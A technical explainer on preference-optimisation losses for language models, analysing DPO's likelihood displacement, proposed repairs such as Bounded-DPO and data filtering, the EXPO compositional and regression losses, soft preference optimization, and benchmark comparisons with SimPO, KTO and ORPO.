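Keeping the preferred response from becoming less likely halves the separation here. When k = 0, training uses only the preferred response, but the rejected one still gains more. The best k depends on the gradients of each pair, so a fixed value will be too high for some pairs and too low for others. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the rejected term only when the response enters a certain regime, and *ACPO* (2026) scales it dynamically for vision-language models.

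Adding a supervised term to the loss directly raises the probability of the preferred response. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that the term's weight stays at α while DPO's weight, λs, shrinks during training. At the common settings λ = 0.1 and α = 1, the term pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and twenty times as strongly at the start. They plotted the combined loss for a reference with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Values of α up to 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, 1 worked as intended, and 10 moved the policy far from the reference.

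In the gradient example, α = 0.03 is enough to stop the initial fall at λ = 0.1. At α = 1, both responses gain, and the rejected one gains about 1.5 times as much. These values assume that the supervised term sums over tokens. If the code instead averages over a 200-token response, α = 1 acts like 0.005 and no longer prevents the fall, so a reported α can't be interpreted without knowing whether the term is summed or averaged.

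The supervised term also introduces a third target, different from both π* and the reference. If each pair of responses in the earlier example with A, B and C is compared equally often, training on this term alone would lead to (0.51, 0.36, 0.13), the share of comparisons that each response wins. This target changes with how often each response appears in the data.

DPO-Positive changes the DPO loss only when the preferred response falls below its reference probability. It then multiplies the weight on that response's log-ratio by 1 + κ. Cho and colleagues show that this penalizes the fall more heavily but does not prevent it, contrary to the description in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. At κ = 5, a policy that halves the preferred response's probability can return to the starting loss by making the rejected response 64 times less probable. If the rejected response is 100 tokens long, the probability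 of each token needs to fall by only 4% on average.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of the policy (weight m) and the reference (weight 1 − m). As long as the loss on a pair is no higher than at the start, u_w must be at least 1 − m + m·u_l, so the preferred response keeps at least a fraction 1 − m of its reference probability, or half when m = 0.5. Their guarantee covers a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one of them rises.

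The drawback is that the rejected response soon has little effect on training. At m = 0.5, the push on it starts at half the push on the preferred response and drops to 9% of it once the rejected response's probability is a tenth of what the reference gave it. A 100-token response reaches that point when each token's probability falls by about 2%. From then on, the method is close to supervised training on preferred responses. Bounded-DPO also reduces, but does not remove, the damage to good prompts. On a two-response prompt where the reference already equals π*, the initial push away from the reference is m times DPO's. Cho and colleagues report that Bounded-DPO outperformed DPO, DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term.

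Calibrated losses give each log-ratio its own target, typically positive for preferred and negative for rejected responses. This controls both probabilities, but the correct level differs between prompts because, in the RLHF solution, λ log u equals the reward minus λ log Z(x), and Z(x) is unknown. With a shared target t, the loss also pushes B in conflicting directions, up when it is paired with C and down when it is paired with A.

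*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) penalises the response the reference model would produce by always choosing the most likely token, because squeezing is likely to favour that response. The penalty applies only while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. On AlpacaEval 2, Sun reports relative gains in length-adjusted win rate of 5.3% and 4.4% over the baselines on two models. The method, also abbreviated DPOP, needs an extra generated response for every prompt and could do harm where the penalised response is good.

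*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix the problem through the choice of divergence, while *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser. The second method computes each gradient at a slightly perturbed version of the output layer, which discourages movement in directions where the loss curves sharply. According to the paper's analysis, the squeeze grows fastest in those directions.

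### Changing the data or the starting model

Filtering removes the pairs that cause trouble without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO on this subset raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback if the pairs came from human raters, though less so if a model can generate more. Adding a supervised term to the loss and training on the full dataset also prevented the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less than filtering did.

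Most of the harmful pairs contained two responses of the same type, so a developer who wants a model to refuse can use a simpler filter that keeps only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. The CHES scores mostly matched this rule. They are more useful for tasks without such clear categories.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links displacement to noisy pairs, in which the preference signal is weak or ambiguous. Requiring a minimum difference in quality is therefore another sensible filter. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) samples several responses, scores them with a language model, and pairs the best with the worst only if their scores differ by at least 0.5. It also removes near-duplicates with a word-overlap score above 0.95, though that threshold would miss two refusals worded differently.

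Ren and Sutherland first fine-tune the starting model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO begins lowering their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained only on preferred responses, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%. The method adds no setting to the loss, but it temporarily trains the model to give bad answers, which is hard to justify if the rejected responses are dangerous.

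### When a fall is harmless or correct

Some preferred responses should become less probable. In the three-response example, B usually wins against C, but both π* and the DPO minimiser at λ = 1 give B a lower probability than the reference's 0.4. A repair that held B at 0.4 would keep the policy from reaching either distribution.

The average can fall for the same reason. Suppose the three pairs are equally common and the labels follow the preference probabilities. At the exact DPO minimiser, the average log-probability of the preferred responses is 0.03 below its value under the reference model at λ = 1 and 3.9 below it at λ = 0.1. A run that reaches this minimiser, as intended, therefore meets the definition of likelihood displacement.

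If both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference model, as the theory assumes, the average of log(π/π_ref) over all responses is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for every policy π that differs from the reference. Training therefore cannot raise the preferred responses' average log-probability without lowering the rejected responses' average by more.

Many falls in the probability of preferred responses also seem harmless in practice. Razin and colleagues note that DPO and similar methods have improved general instruction following, which would be surprising if displacement usually did serious damage. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two parts of DPO's gradient and found that the preferred responses had most of the effect on data like the training set. The rejected responses had a visible effect later in training, on data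 unlike the training set. They may therefore help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning, and a fix that stops lowering their probabilities too soon could lose some of that advantage.

### What to log during a run

Neither the training loss nor the gap shows whether a fall in probability is harmful. A developer should log the average log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately, on both training and held-out pairs, in total and per token. A fall of 20 in the total log-probability of a 200-token response is a drop of only about 10% in each token's probability, on average. The share of pairs whose preferred response became less likely is also useful, because a few extreme pairs can dominate an average.

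Two of Ren and Sutherland's measurements take little compute to add for a few hundred prompts. One is the log-probability of paraphrases of the preferred response, and the other is the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in that response. The developer should still generate responses to a fixed set of prompts at every checkpoint, read them, and measure the behaviour that training is meant to improve, such as the refusal rate.

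| Preferred | Rejected | Other signs | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Samples improve | Continue |
| Falls | Falls faster | Samples improve, including on held-out prompts | Continue, and keep checking samples |
| Falls | Falls faster | Paraphrases fall, the likeliest tokens gain, samples become repetitive | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then weaken the rejected term or fine-tune on both responses first |
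| Falls | Falls | The target behaviour gets worse | Stop, remove pairs with similar responses and restart from the reference |
| Rises | Rises | The gap stalls or shrinks | Reduce the supervised term or restore weight to the rejected one |

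## Losses that state the preference and reference targets separately

Explicit preference optimization (EXPO), proposed by Hu and colleagues, removes DPO's comparison with the reference model from the preference loss, whereas most repairs for likelihood displacement keep it there. An EXPO loss has separate targets for human preferences and the reference model, weighted by λ. Hu and colleagues propose two such losses. The compositional loss adds one term for each target, while the regression loss fits the policy to the average of the targets. The compositional loss first appeared in 2024 as TYPO ("tame your preference optimization").

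### The compositional loss

The loss is the average over labelled pairs of

log( 1 + π(y_l|x)/π(y_w|x) )

plus λ · KL(π_ref‖π), with λ between zero and infinity. The first term does not involve the reference model. It equals the DPO loss with λ = 1 and a uniform reference.

To see what the first term aims at, define the policy's own preference probability as

p_π(y1 ≻ y2|x) = π(y1|x) / ( π(y1|x) + π(y2|x) )

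This is the chance that the policy answered y1, given that it answered either y1 or y2. The first term is then −log p_π(y_w ≻ y_l|x). If a share p* of raters prefer y1, its average over raters is

−p* log p_π − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_π) = KL(p*‖p_π) + H(p*)

The divergence is between two distributions over "y1 wins" and "y2 wins", and H(p*) is the entropy of the labels. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so the term is lowest when p_π equals p* on every pair, which defines the preference-matching policy, π*.

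Apart from a constant, the second term, KL(π_ref‖π), is the average of −log π(y|x) over responses drawn from the reference. This is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on the reference's own text. A developer can estimate it from samples generated before training, whereas RLHF's penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), needs samples from the policy as it changes.

When a prompt has only two responses, p_π(A ≻ B) is simply the probability of A, and both terms have the same form. Their sum is

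−Σ_y ( π*(y|x) + λπ_ref(y|x) ) log π(y|x)

plus a constant. A sum of this kind is lowest when the policy is proportional to the weights in front of the logarithm, so the minimiser is

π(y|x) = ( π*(y|x) + λπ_ref(y|x) ) / (1 + λ)

EXPO therefore averages the two policies, while the DPO minimiser multiplies π_ref by a power of π*. The table compares them at λ = 1 when people prefer A two to one, so π* gives A a probability of 67%.

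| Reference's probability of A | DPO | Compositional EXPO |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 80% | 67% |
| 10% | 18% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 33% |

The average leaves a correct reference unchanged and can bring back a good response that the reference almost never gives, but it only partly removes a bad one. Suppose the reference gives an unsafe response half the time and 99% of people reject it. At λ = 1, DPO cuts the response's probability to 1%, while EXPO cuts it only to 25.5%, because the EXPO minimiser keeps at least λ/(1 + λ) of the probability the reference gave each response. Even at λ = 0.05, the unsafe response would appear 3.3% of the time. The product is the better rule for a developer whose main aim is to eliminate some behaviour.

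### The regression loss

The second loss puts both targets on the same scale before averaging them. Let p_ref be the preference probability that the reference implies, defined in the same way as p_π. For a labelled pair, the loss is

( p_π(y_w ≻ y_l|x) − [ λ p_ref(y_w ≻ y_l|x) + (1 − λ) p*(y_w ≻ y_l|x) ] )²

and λ now runs from 0 to 1.

Nobody knows p*, so Hu and colleagues replace it with 1, because y_w won. This seems to overstate every preference, but the errors cancel on average. Fix the order of the two responses and let z be 1 if y1 wins and 0 if y2 wins. The loss with the label in place of p* is then (p_π − λp_ref − (1 − λ)z)², whichever response won, because swapping the responses turns every probability into 1 minus itself and leaves the square unchanged. Averaging over raters gives

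( p_π − λp_ref − (1 − λ)p* )² + (1 − λ)² p*(1 − p*)

The second part is the variance of the label, which the policy can't affect, so each label gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient under the true p*. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A, the reference is split evenly between A and B, and λ = 0.5. The target for A is then 0.75 when A wins and 0.25 when B wins. The weighted average is 0.583, halfway between 0.5 and 0.667.

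The substitution works because the label enters the target linearly. Hu and colleagues consider a version closer to IPO, which would average log-odds instead of probabilities, but reject it because Jensen's inequality rules out the substitution, which makes an unbiased implementation difficult. The policy that version aims for is easier to reach than they suggest. The rejected loss has a minimiser proportional to π_ref^λ · π*^(1−λ). Soft preference learning, the loss by Slocum and colleagues with separate weights for policy and reference, reaches the same policy from ordinary labels if α = 1 + β and β/(1 + β) = λ.

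Another advantage of averaging log-odds is that the averages always correspond to a real policy, whereas averages of preference probabilities may contradict one another. The targets for the three-response example at λ = 0.5 are as follows.

| Pair | p_ref | p* | Target | Odds at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 1.40 |
| B over C | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.708 | 2.43 |
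| A over C | 0.667 | 0.857 | 0.762 | 3.20 |

A policy that makes A 1.4 times as probable as B, and B 2.43 times as probable as C, must make A 3.4 times as probable as C, but the third target is 3.2. No policy meets all three targets, so minimizing the regression loss gives compromise odds of about 1.38, 2.38 and 3.28. The conflict is small here and disappears at both ends of the range, where all the targets come from a single policy.

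With more than two responses, both losses give a policy close to the average of π* and π_ref, but not exactly equal to it. These are the minimisers for the running example, with the three pairs equally common.

| Loss | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (π*) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Compositional | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Compositional | 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Compositional | 10 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
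| Regression | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Regression | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Regression | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Both (π_ref) | ∞ or 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

### Why both losses pass the two tests

Neither EXPO loss is ratio-based. When the policy equals the reference, every ratio is 1, so a ratio-based loss has the same value whatever the reference is. The EXPO losses still depend on the probability the reference assigns to each response, so their values can differ between a good starting point and a bad one.

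Both losses satisfy preservation. Suppose π_ref = π* on some prompt. In the compositional loss, π* then minimises both the preference term and the reference term, so it minimises their sum for every λ. In the regression loss, p_ref equals p* on every pair, so their weighted average is also p*, and π* matches every target. An unconstrained policy can minimise the loss separately on each prompt, so preserving π* on some prompts doesn't prevent it from moving toward π* on prompts where the reference is wrong.

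For the strong interpolation criterion, write S(π) for the preference term, K(π) for KL(π_ref‖π), and π_λ for the minimiser of S + λK. The minimiser does at least as well as π_ref, for which K is zero:

S(π_λ) + λK(π_λ) ≤ S(π_ref)

S is never negative, so K(π_λ) is at most S(π_ref)/λ. This bound shrinks to zero as λ grows, so the policy approaches π_ref. The minimiser's total loss is also no higher than that of π*, so S(π_λ) exceeds the minimum of S by at most λK(π*). This excess vanishes as λ shrinks to zero, and the policy approaches π*.

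As λ rises, the policy's divergence from the reference, K, never increases, and its fit to the preferences never improves. For any two settings λ1 < λ2, each minimiser has a loss no higher than the other's at its own setting. Adding these two inequalities shows that K at λ2 can't be higher than K at λ1, and it follows that the fit at λ2 can't be better than the fit at λ1.

For the regression loss, the targets approach p* as λ goes to 0 and p_ref as λ goes to 1, and in each limit a single policy meets all the targets. Hu and colleagues assert this result but don't write out the proof.

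These arguments require that no preference be unanimous, because a unanimous preference would make K(π*) infinite wherever the reference gives the losing response any probability. The labelled pairs must also link all the responses, directly or through a chain of comparisons, or else the preference probabilities don't determine π*. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a stronger result for the preference term. If every pair can appear in the data and the policy is unconstrained, π* is the term's only minimiser and only stationary point, so gradient descent can't get stuck elsewhere.

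### A training step for each loss

The compositional loss needs text from the reference, and a step works as follows.

1. Before training starts, generate responses to the prompts from the reference. Hu and colleagues generated one for each prompt, of at most 256 tokens.
2. For a batch of labelled pairs, compute the policy's log-probabilities for y_w, y_l and the generated response y_s.
3. Update the policy to lower log(1 + exp(log π(y_l|x) − log π(y_w|x))) − λ log π(y_s|x).

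The reference model can stay out of memory during training because the loss uses only its samples. The policy has to process three responses instead of DPO's two, so a training step takes up to about 50% more compute if the responses have similar lengths, but the second term can use unlabeled prompts.

The regression loss costs the same as DPO.

1. Before training, compute the reference's log-probabilities for both responses in each pair, and from them p_ref = σ(log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)).
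2. During training, compute p_π in the same way from the policy.
3. Update the policy to lower (p_π − λp_ref − 1 + λ)².

Hu and colleagues trained for one epoch on the Anthropic dialogue data, with a learning rate of 10^−6 and batches of 40 pairs. Their settings for λ vary widely.

| Model and data | Compositional λ | Regression λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, Anthropic dialogue | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B, IMDb film reviews | 0.1 | 0.01 |
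| Llama-3-Base-8B, UltraFeedback | none reported | 0.2 |

With two responses, the reference's share of the average is λ/(1 + λ) in the compositional loss and λ in the regression loss. On the dialogue data, its share is therefore about 5% in the compositional loss and 20% in the regression loss. On the film reviews, the compositional loss gives it the larger share, about 9% compared with 1%. Knowing a good λ for one loss is little help in choosing λ for the other, and neither corresponds to DPO's λ.

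The proof of preservation doesn't apply when the reference samples come from a truncated version of π_ref. The 2024 experiments used top-p sampling at 0.8, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 80%. Minimising −log π on these samples pulls the policy toward the truncated distribution. If A, B and C were single tokens with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, C would never appear in the samples, and the reference term alone would pull the policy toward probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Sampling from the full distribution avoids this problem, but the samples then include some of the reference model's worst text.

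Another drawback of using one sample per prompt is that a policy that could fit each prompt independently could minimise the reference term by always giving the sampled response. In practice a network generalises across prompts, but the guarantee about π_ref assumes many samples per prompt. Comparing the two models' full next-token distributions at every position of the sampled text is less noisy. Summed over positions and averaged over untruncated samples from the reference, these token-level divergences equal KL(π_ref‖π) exactly. For this comparison, the developer must run the reference model during training or store its output distributions.

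### Soft preference optimization

Separating the two targets was not a new idea in EXPO. *Soft Preference Optimization*, released in May 2024, combines a very similar preference term with a penalty over the policy's whole output distribution. Its preference term is

−(1/α) log( π(y_w|x)^α / ( π(y_w|x)^α + π(y_l|x)^α ) )

and the penalty is usually KL(π‖π_ref), the same divergence as in RLHF. (The method is unrelated to soft preference learning, despite the name.)

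At α = 1, the preference term is identical to EXPO's. At other values, its minimiser is proportional to exp(r*/α), or equivalently to π* raised to the power 1/α. In the running example, the minimiser is (0.47, 0.33, 0.19) at α = 2 and (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) at α = 0.5, and it approaches the single-best-response policy as α goes to zero. A developer can therefore set the preference endpoint with α and use a separate weight λ on the penalty to set how closely to follow the reference, whereas DPO uses one number for both.

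With α = 1 and such a weight, the method passes the same two tests as EXPO, for the same reasons. Both terms are lowest at π* when the reference is already right, and each dominates at one end of λ's range. The methods differ mainly in the direction of the divergence. EXPO's KL(π_ref‖π) mainly penalises dropping the reference's responses, while this method's KL(π‖π_ref) mainly penalises adding new ones.

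Suppose the policy puts 10% of its probability on nonsense that has a total probability of 10^−30 under the reference, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. EXPO's divergence is then only 0.11, while the reverse divergence is about 6.6. The compositional loss therefore protects only weakly against new kinds of bad text, at least once they appear. Hu and colleagues mention that one could use the reverse divergence instead and estimate its gradient by reinforcement learning, but they did not pursue it. Using the reverse divergence at α = 1 would make the compositional loss very close to soft preference optimization.

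The stronger protection requires samples from the current policy, which are slow to generate. *Soft Preference Optimization* saves time by generating a batch periodically and reusing it in between. At each position in a sampled response, the code computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is less noisy than using only the sampled token. The gradient is biased because it ignores how changing the policy affects which texts it samples, but the paper reports that the lower variance outweighed the bias.

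An ablation tested whether the penalty has to cover the whole output distribution by training Llama-2-7B on AlpacaFarm data with the same preference term and four different regularisers. GPT-4 Turbo compared each resulting model with the supervised model on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. The model trained with a penalty on the policy's own samples won 60.8% of comparisons. Two models whose penalties were computed only on responses in the dataset won 59.7% and 59.9%, and one trained with a supervised term on the preferred responses, −log π(y_w|x), won 54.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the first three results are indistinguishable, but the fourth suggests that the supervised term is a poor substitute for a reference target. According to the paper, contrastive preference optimization by Xu and colleagues (2024) combines this supervised term with the same preference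 term, which it reached as an approximation to DPO that takes less compute.

Yang and colleagues' constrained preference optimization aims to make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one in every labelled pair, but EXPO doesn't. For example, if two thirds of people prefer A and the reference gives it 10%, the minimiser of EXPO's compositional loss gives A a probability below one half whenever λ is above 0.42. When people split 51 to 49 on a pair, EXPO's preference target is 51%, while a constraint that requires a clear margin would push the probability higher.

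### Length and vanishing gradients

The preference terms in EXPO use the raw probabilities of whole responses. This makes the theory clean, but for text it means that the margin between two responses depends on their lengths. If each token has a probability of one half, a response 20 tokens longer than its rival has a log-probability margin of about −14. EXPO keeps these length differences, whereas DPO subtracts the reference model's margin, so they cancel at the start of training and every pair gets equal weight in the gradient.

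The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the policy's margin at the start of training, when the policy still equals the reference. DPO uses λ = 0.1 and regression EXPO uses λ = 0.2. The table omits the reference term of compositional EXPO because its average gradient is zero at this point.

| Margin of the preferred response | DPO | Compositional EXPO | Regression EXPO |
|---|---|---|---|
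| −14 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |
| −5 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| +5 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |

The compositional loss gives the most weight to pairs whose preferred response is much less probable than the rejected one, often because it is longer. A pair that starts with a log-probability difference of −14 keeps almost its full weight until the policy ranks the two responses about equally. This avoids a problem with DPO, whose weight on a pair can shrink before the policy ranks the preferred response higher. But the loss also keeps strongly favoring the longer response until the policy has offset the effect of length, so it may reward length for its own sake.

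The regression loss has the opposite problem. Its gradient contains the factor p_π(1 − p_π), which vanishes when the preference probability is near 0 or 1, even if that is the wrong extreme. Hu and colleagues present the bounded loss as an advantage over IPO, whose gradients can be arbitrarily large. But the same bound means that the model learns very little from a pair it gets badly wrong. If the widely spread reference margins that Yang and colleagues measured follow a normal distribution, only about 8% of pairs lie between −5 and +5, and a model trained with regression EXPO would learn mostly from those.

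This might also explain why raising the regression loss's λ from 0.2 to 0.5 made little difference on the dialogue data. When p_ref is close to 1, the target is close to 1 at any λ, and when p_ref is close to 0, the target changes with λ but the gradient is too small for the change to matter. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of their pairs had a p_ref close to 0 or 1.

Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would bring the margins into a useful range, and Hu and colleagues list this length normalisation among the changes that EXPO could adopt. But the policy's preference probability would then depend on average token probabilities, and matching it to p* would no longer lead to π*. The exponent α in soft preference optimization has a similar drawback. With α = 0.1, a margin of −14 acts like −1.4, which keeps the gradient useful on long responses, but the minimiser becomes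 π* raised to the tenth power. The method also gives less weight to pairs in which both responses are improbable. This does not change the minimiser, because the weight is the same whichever response wins.

### Single labels and responses outside the data

The regression loss replaces p* with a label because the errors average out over many labels. They can't average out if a pair appears only once, with a single label. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A, the reference already gives A 67%, and the single label favours A. With λ = 0.2, the regression target for A is 93%. The compositional loss with λ = 0.05 is lowest when A is at 98%. If the label favoured B instead, the two losses would move A to 13% and 3% respectively. On such data, neither loss preserves good behaviour unless the network treats similar prompts alike and so averages their labels.

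The minimum is at least finite, unlike DPO's. With the running example's reference of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and a single label favouring A over B, the compositional loss at λ = 0.05 is minimised at (0.785, 0.015, 0.200). A is then 51 times as probable as B, and C keeps its reference probability. This loss is closely related to the pessimistic version of DPO by Fisch and colleagues, which also adds KL(π_ref‖π). Pessimistic DPO becomes the compositional loss if DPO's λ is fixed at 1 and the reference is removed from its preference term.

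The regression loss does not protect C in this way. With λ = 0.2, its target for A over B is 0.9. The policies (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) and (0.009, 0.001, 0.990) both meet this target exactly, although the second gives C 99% of the time and C appears in no comparison. Regression EXPO uses the reference only on labelled pairs, so, like DPO and IPO, it does not keep the policy close to the reference on responses outside the data. A developer who chooses it because it needs less computation could add the compositional loss's reference term, which has its minimum at the same policy as the regression loss wherever the reference is already right.

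Better labels would help both losses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces the single winner with an estimate of the share of raters who prefer each response, simulated with feedback from language models. Using its own weighted version of the preference losses, it reports consistent gains over the baselines on Reddit summaries, Anthropic's dialogue data and a planning dataset. EXPO could use such estimates without any new derivation, since both losses are defined in terms of p* and use the label only as a substitute for it. If the estimated share is 0.67, the regression target in the example above becomes 67%, and a reference model that was already right is left unchanged. The estimates have to be accurate, though, because a language model that always reports 95% agreement would bring back most of the overshoot.

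## Comparing losses on language models

If the theorems matter in practice, a trained DPO model should give less varied answers and drift from its reference on prompts that the reference already handled well. Published comparisons mostly measure how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's, rather than either of these effects.

### The EXPO experiments

Hu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model from 2023, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. For every loss, they used a reference model made by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more helpful and harmless than the dataset's preferred response, with the two shown in random order. Both EXPO losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, and than SimPO and KTO, which are outside the ratio-based family. EXPO also did better than DPO and IPO in a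 test on IMDb film reviews.

To measure diversity on the dialogue data, they generated 25 responses to each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of each response overlaps with that of the others, so a lower value means more variety. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and distinct-2 is the same ratio for two-word sequences.

| Loss | Entropy per token | Self-BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
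|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.93 | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| Compositional EXPO | 0.036 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.35 |
| Regression EXPO | 0.035 | 0.88 | 0.023 | 0.33 |

The largest model they trained was Llama-3-Base-8B, with UltraFeedback as the preference data. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

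| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (reference) | 6.33% | 4.04% |
| DPO | 14.62% | 16.71% |
| IPO | 11.16% | 13.31% |
| Regression EXPO | 14.64% | 20.32% |

DPO and EXPO have the same raw win rate, so EXPO's 3.6-point lead comes entirely from the length adjustment. Its answers were probably shorter. The lead is larger than the noise from the choice of questions. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports standard errors of about 0.8 points for similar models on this benchmark. Those errors don't include variation between training runs, which can't be estimated from Hu and colleagues' results because they give only one score per loss.

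The hyperparameter settings are a bigger concern. For DPO and IPO, Hu and colleagues used the best values from the SimPO paper, but their batch size was different, and the best learning rate often depends on batch size. They used λ = 0.2 for EXPO, as on the dialogue data, so there is no sign that they tuned it harder than the baselines. But with so few settings per loss, the ranking could easily change after a more thorough search. The judges were all GPT-4 models, and Hu and colleagues, who ran the tests, had also designed the winning loss.

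### Why the win rates do not test the theory

In the three-response example, π* wins about 55% of comparisons with the reference, and DPO's minimiser at λ = 0.1 wins about 64%. If training reached the minimisers and the judge's preferences matched the raters', DPO should therefore have beaten EXPO on win rate at the settings used.

So EXPO's higher win rates can't be evidence that it reached π*. They might come from the way its losses weight pairs, from shorter answers, or from poor settings for DPO. The reason may not matter to a developer who wants a high win rate. But someone who chooses EXPO to match people's preferences has no direct evidence yet that it does so on text.

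The diversity results fit the theory better, since DPO at small λ should concentrate on few responses, but they are still weak evidence. The comparison doesn't include the reference model, so we can't tell how much variety each loss removed. It uses one value of λ per loss, and a larger λ would probably have made DPO more varied too. Shorter texts also repeat fewer words, which raises the distinct scores without a gain in variety.

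Hu and colleagues tested preservation only on their artificial prompts with three responses each. They did not check whether DPO damages a language model's good answers or whether EXPO protects them.

### SimPO, KTO and ORPO

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model. Its loss on a pair is

−log σ( λ a_w − λ a_l − γ )

where a_w and a_l are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses, and γ is a margin that the preferred response has to exceed. Without the margin and the averaging, and with λ = 1, this is the preference term of the compositional EXPO loss.

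Removing the reference changes what λ does. Suppose all responses have L tokens, γ is zero and there are enough labels to determine the preferences. The minimiser is then proportional to π* raised to the power L/λ, so it equals π* when λ = L. Hu and colleagues used λ = 2, which makes the power 50 for 100-token responses and turns a two-to-one preference into odds of about 10^15 to 1. As λ grows, the minimiser approaches a uniform distribution over all strings, whose samples are almost all gibberish.

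No value of λ therefore recovers the reference model. The reference affects the result only as the starting point for training, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the model moves from it. Hu and colleagues warn that, for this reason, developers can never train SimPO to convergence.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) keeps the reference model but doesn't need pairs, because it learns from single responses labelled good or bad. It uses ideas from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. Some factors that depend on the policy are held constant when computing the gradient, so training does not exactly minimise the stated loss. Hu and colleagues note that this could interfere with convergence.

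Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, again without a reference:

−log π(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log-odds of y_w − log-odds of y_l )

ORPO computes the odds of a response as π/(1 − π), where π is the response's length-normalised probability. Its λ balances imitation of the preferred responses against the preference term. At small λ, the model approaches the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, and at large λ, the preference term dominates. Neither limit is the reference model, so λ does not control how far the model moves from where it started.

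A reference model seems to help most when the starting model has had little supervised training. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of supervised data used before preference training. With only 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the losses without a reference model. All the losses came within 5% of their full-data scores once the starting model had seen about 10% of the data.

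### Matched tuning removes most of the differences

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses using the same starting models, data and hyperparameter search. For each loss, they tried at least six values of the trade-off parameter and four learning rates. The table shows each loss at its best setting. For the Reddit results, GPT-4o compared a 3-billion-parameter model's summaries with existing ones. The ArenaHard results are for Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark of difficult user requests.

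| Loss | Compares the two responses directly | Reddit summaries | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Yes | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Yes | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Yes | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | No | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | No | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | No | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | No | 87.2% | 13.5% |

The first four losses depend on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The last four push each score towards its own target. On the summaries, seven of the eight losses are within three points of one another. On ArenaHard, each of the first four losses beats each of the last four. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, so this result would happen by chance about 1.4% of the time. Within the first group, the confidence intervals are about two points either way, and they overlap.

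DPO and IPO are nearly equal here, but IPO trailed DPO by more than three points in the EXPO experiments. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of all eight. This suggests that IPO's poor score in the EXPO experiments came more from its settings than from its loss.

The training procedure around the loss can matter even more. In its original one-stage form, ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% with Llama 3.1 8B. When Gorbatovski and colleagues moved supervised training into a separate first stage and then trained on the preference term alone, the win rate rose to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Someone who compared DPO only with the original ORPO would have wrongly blamed the odds ratio for ORPO's lower win rate.

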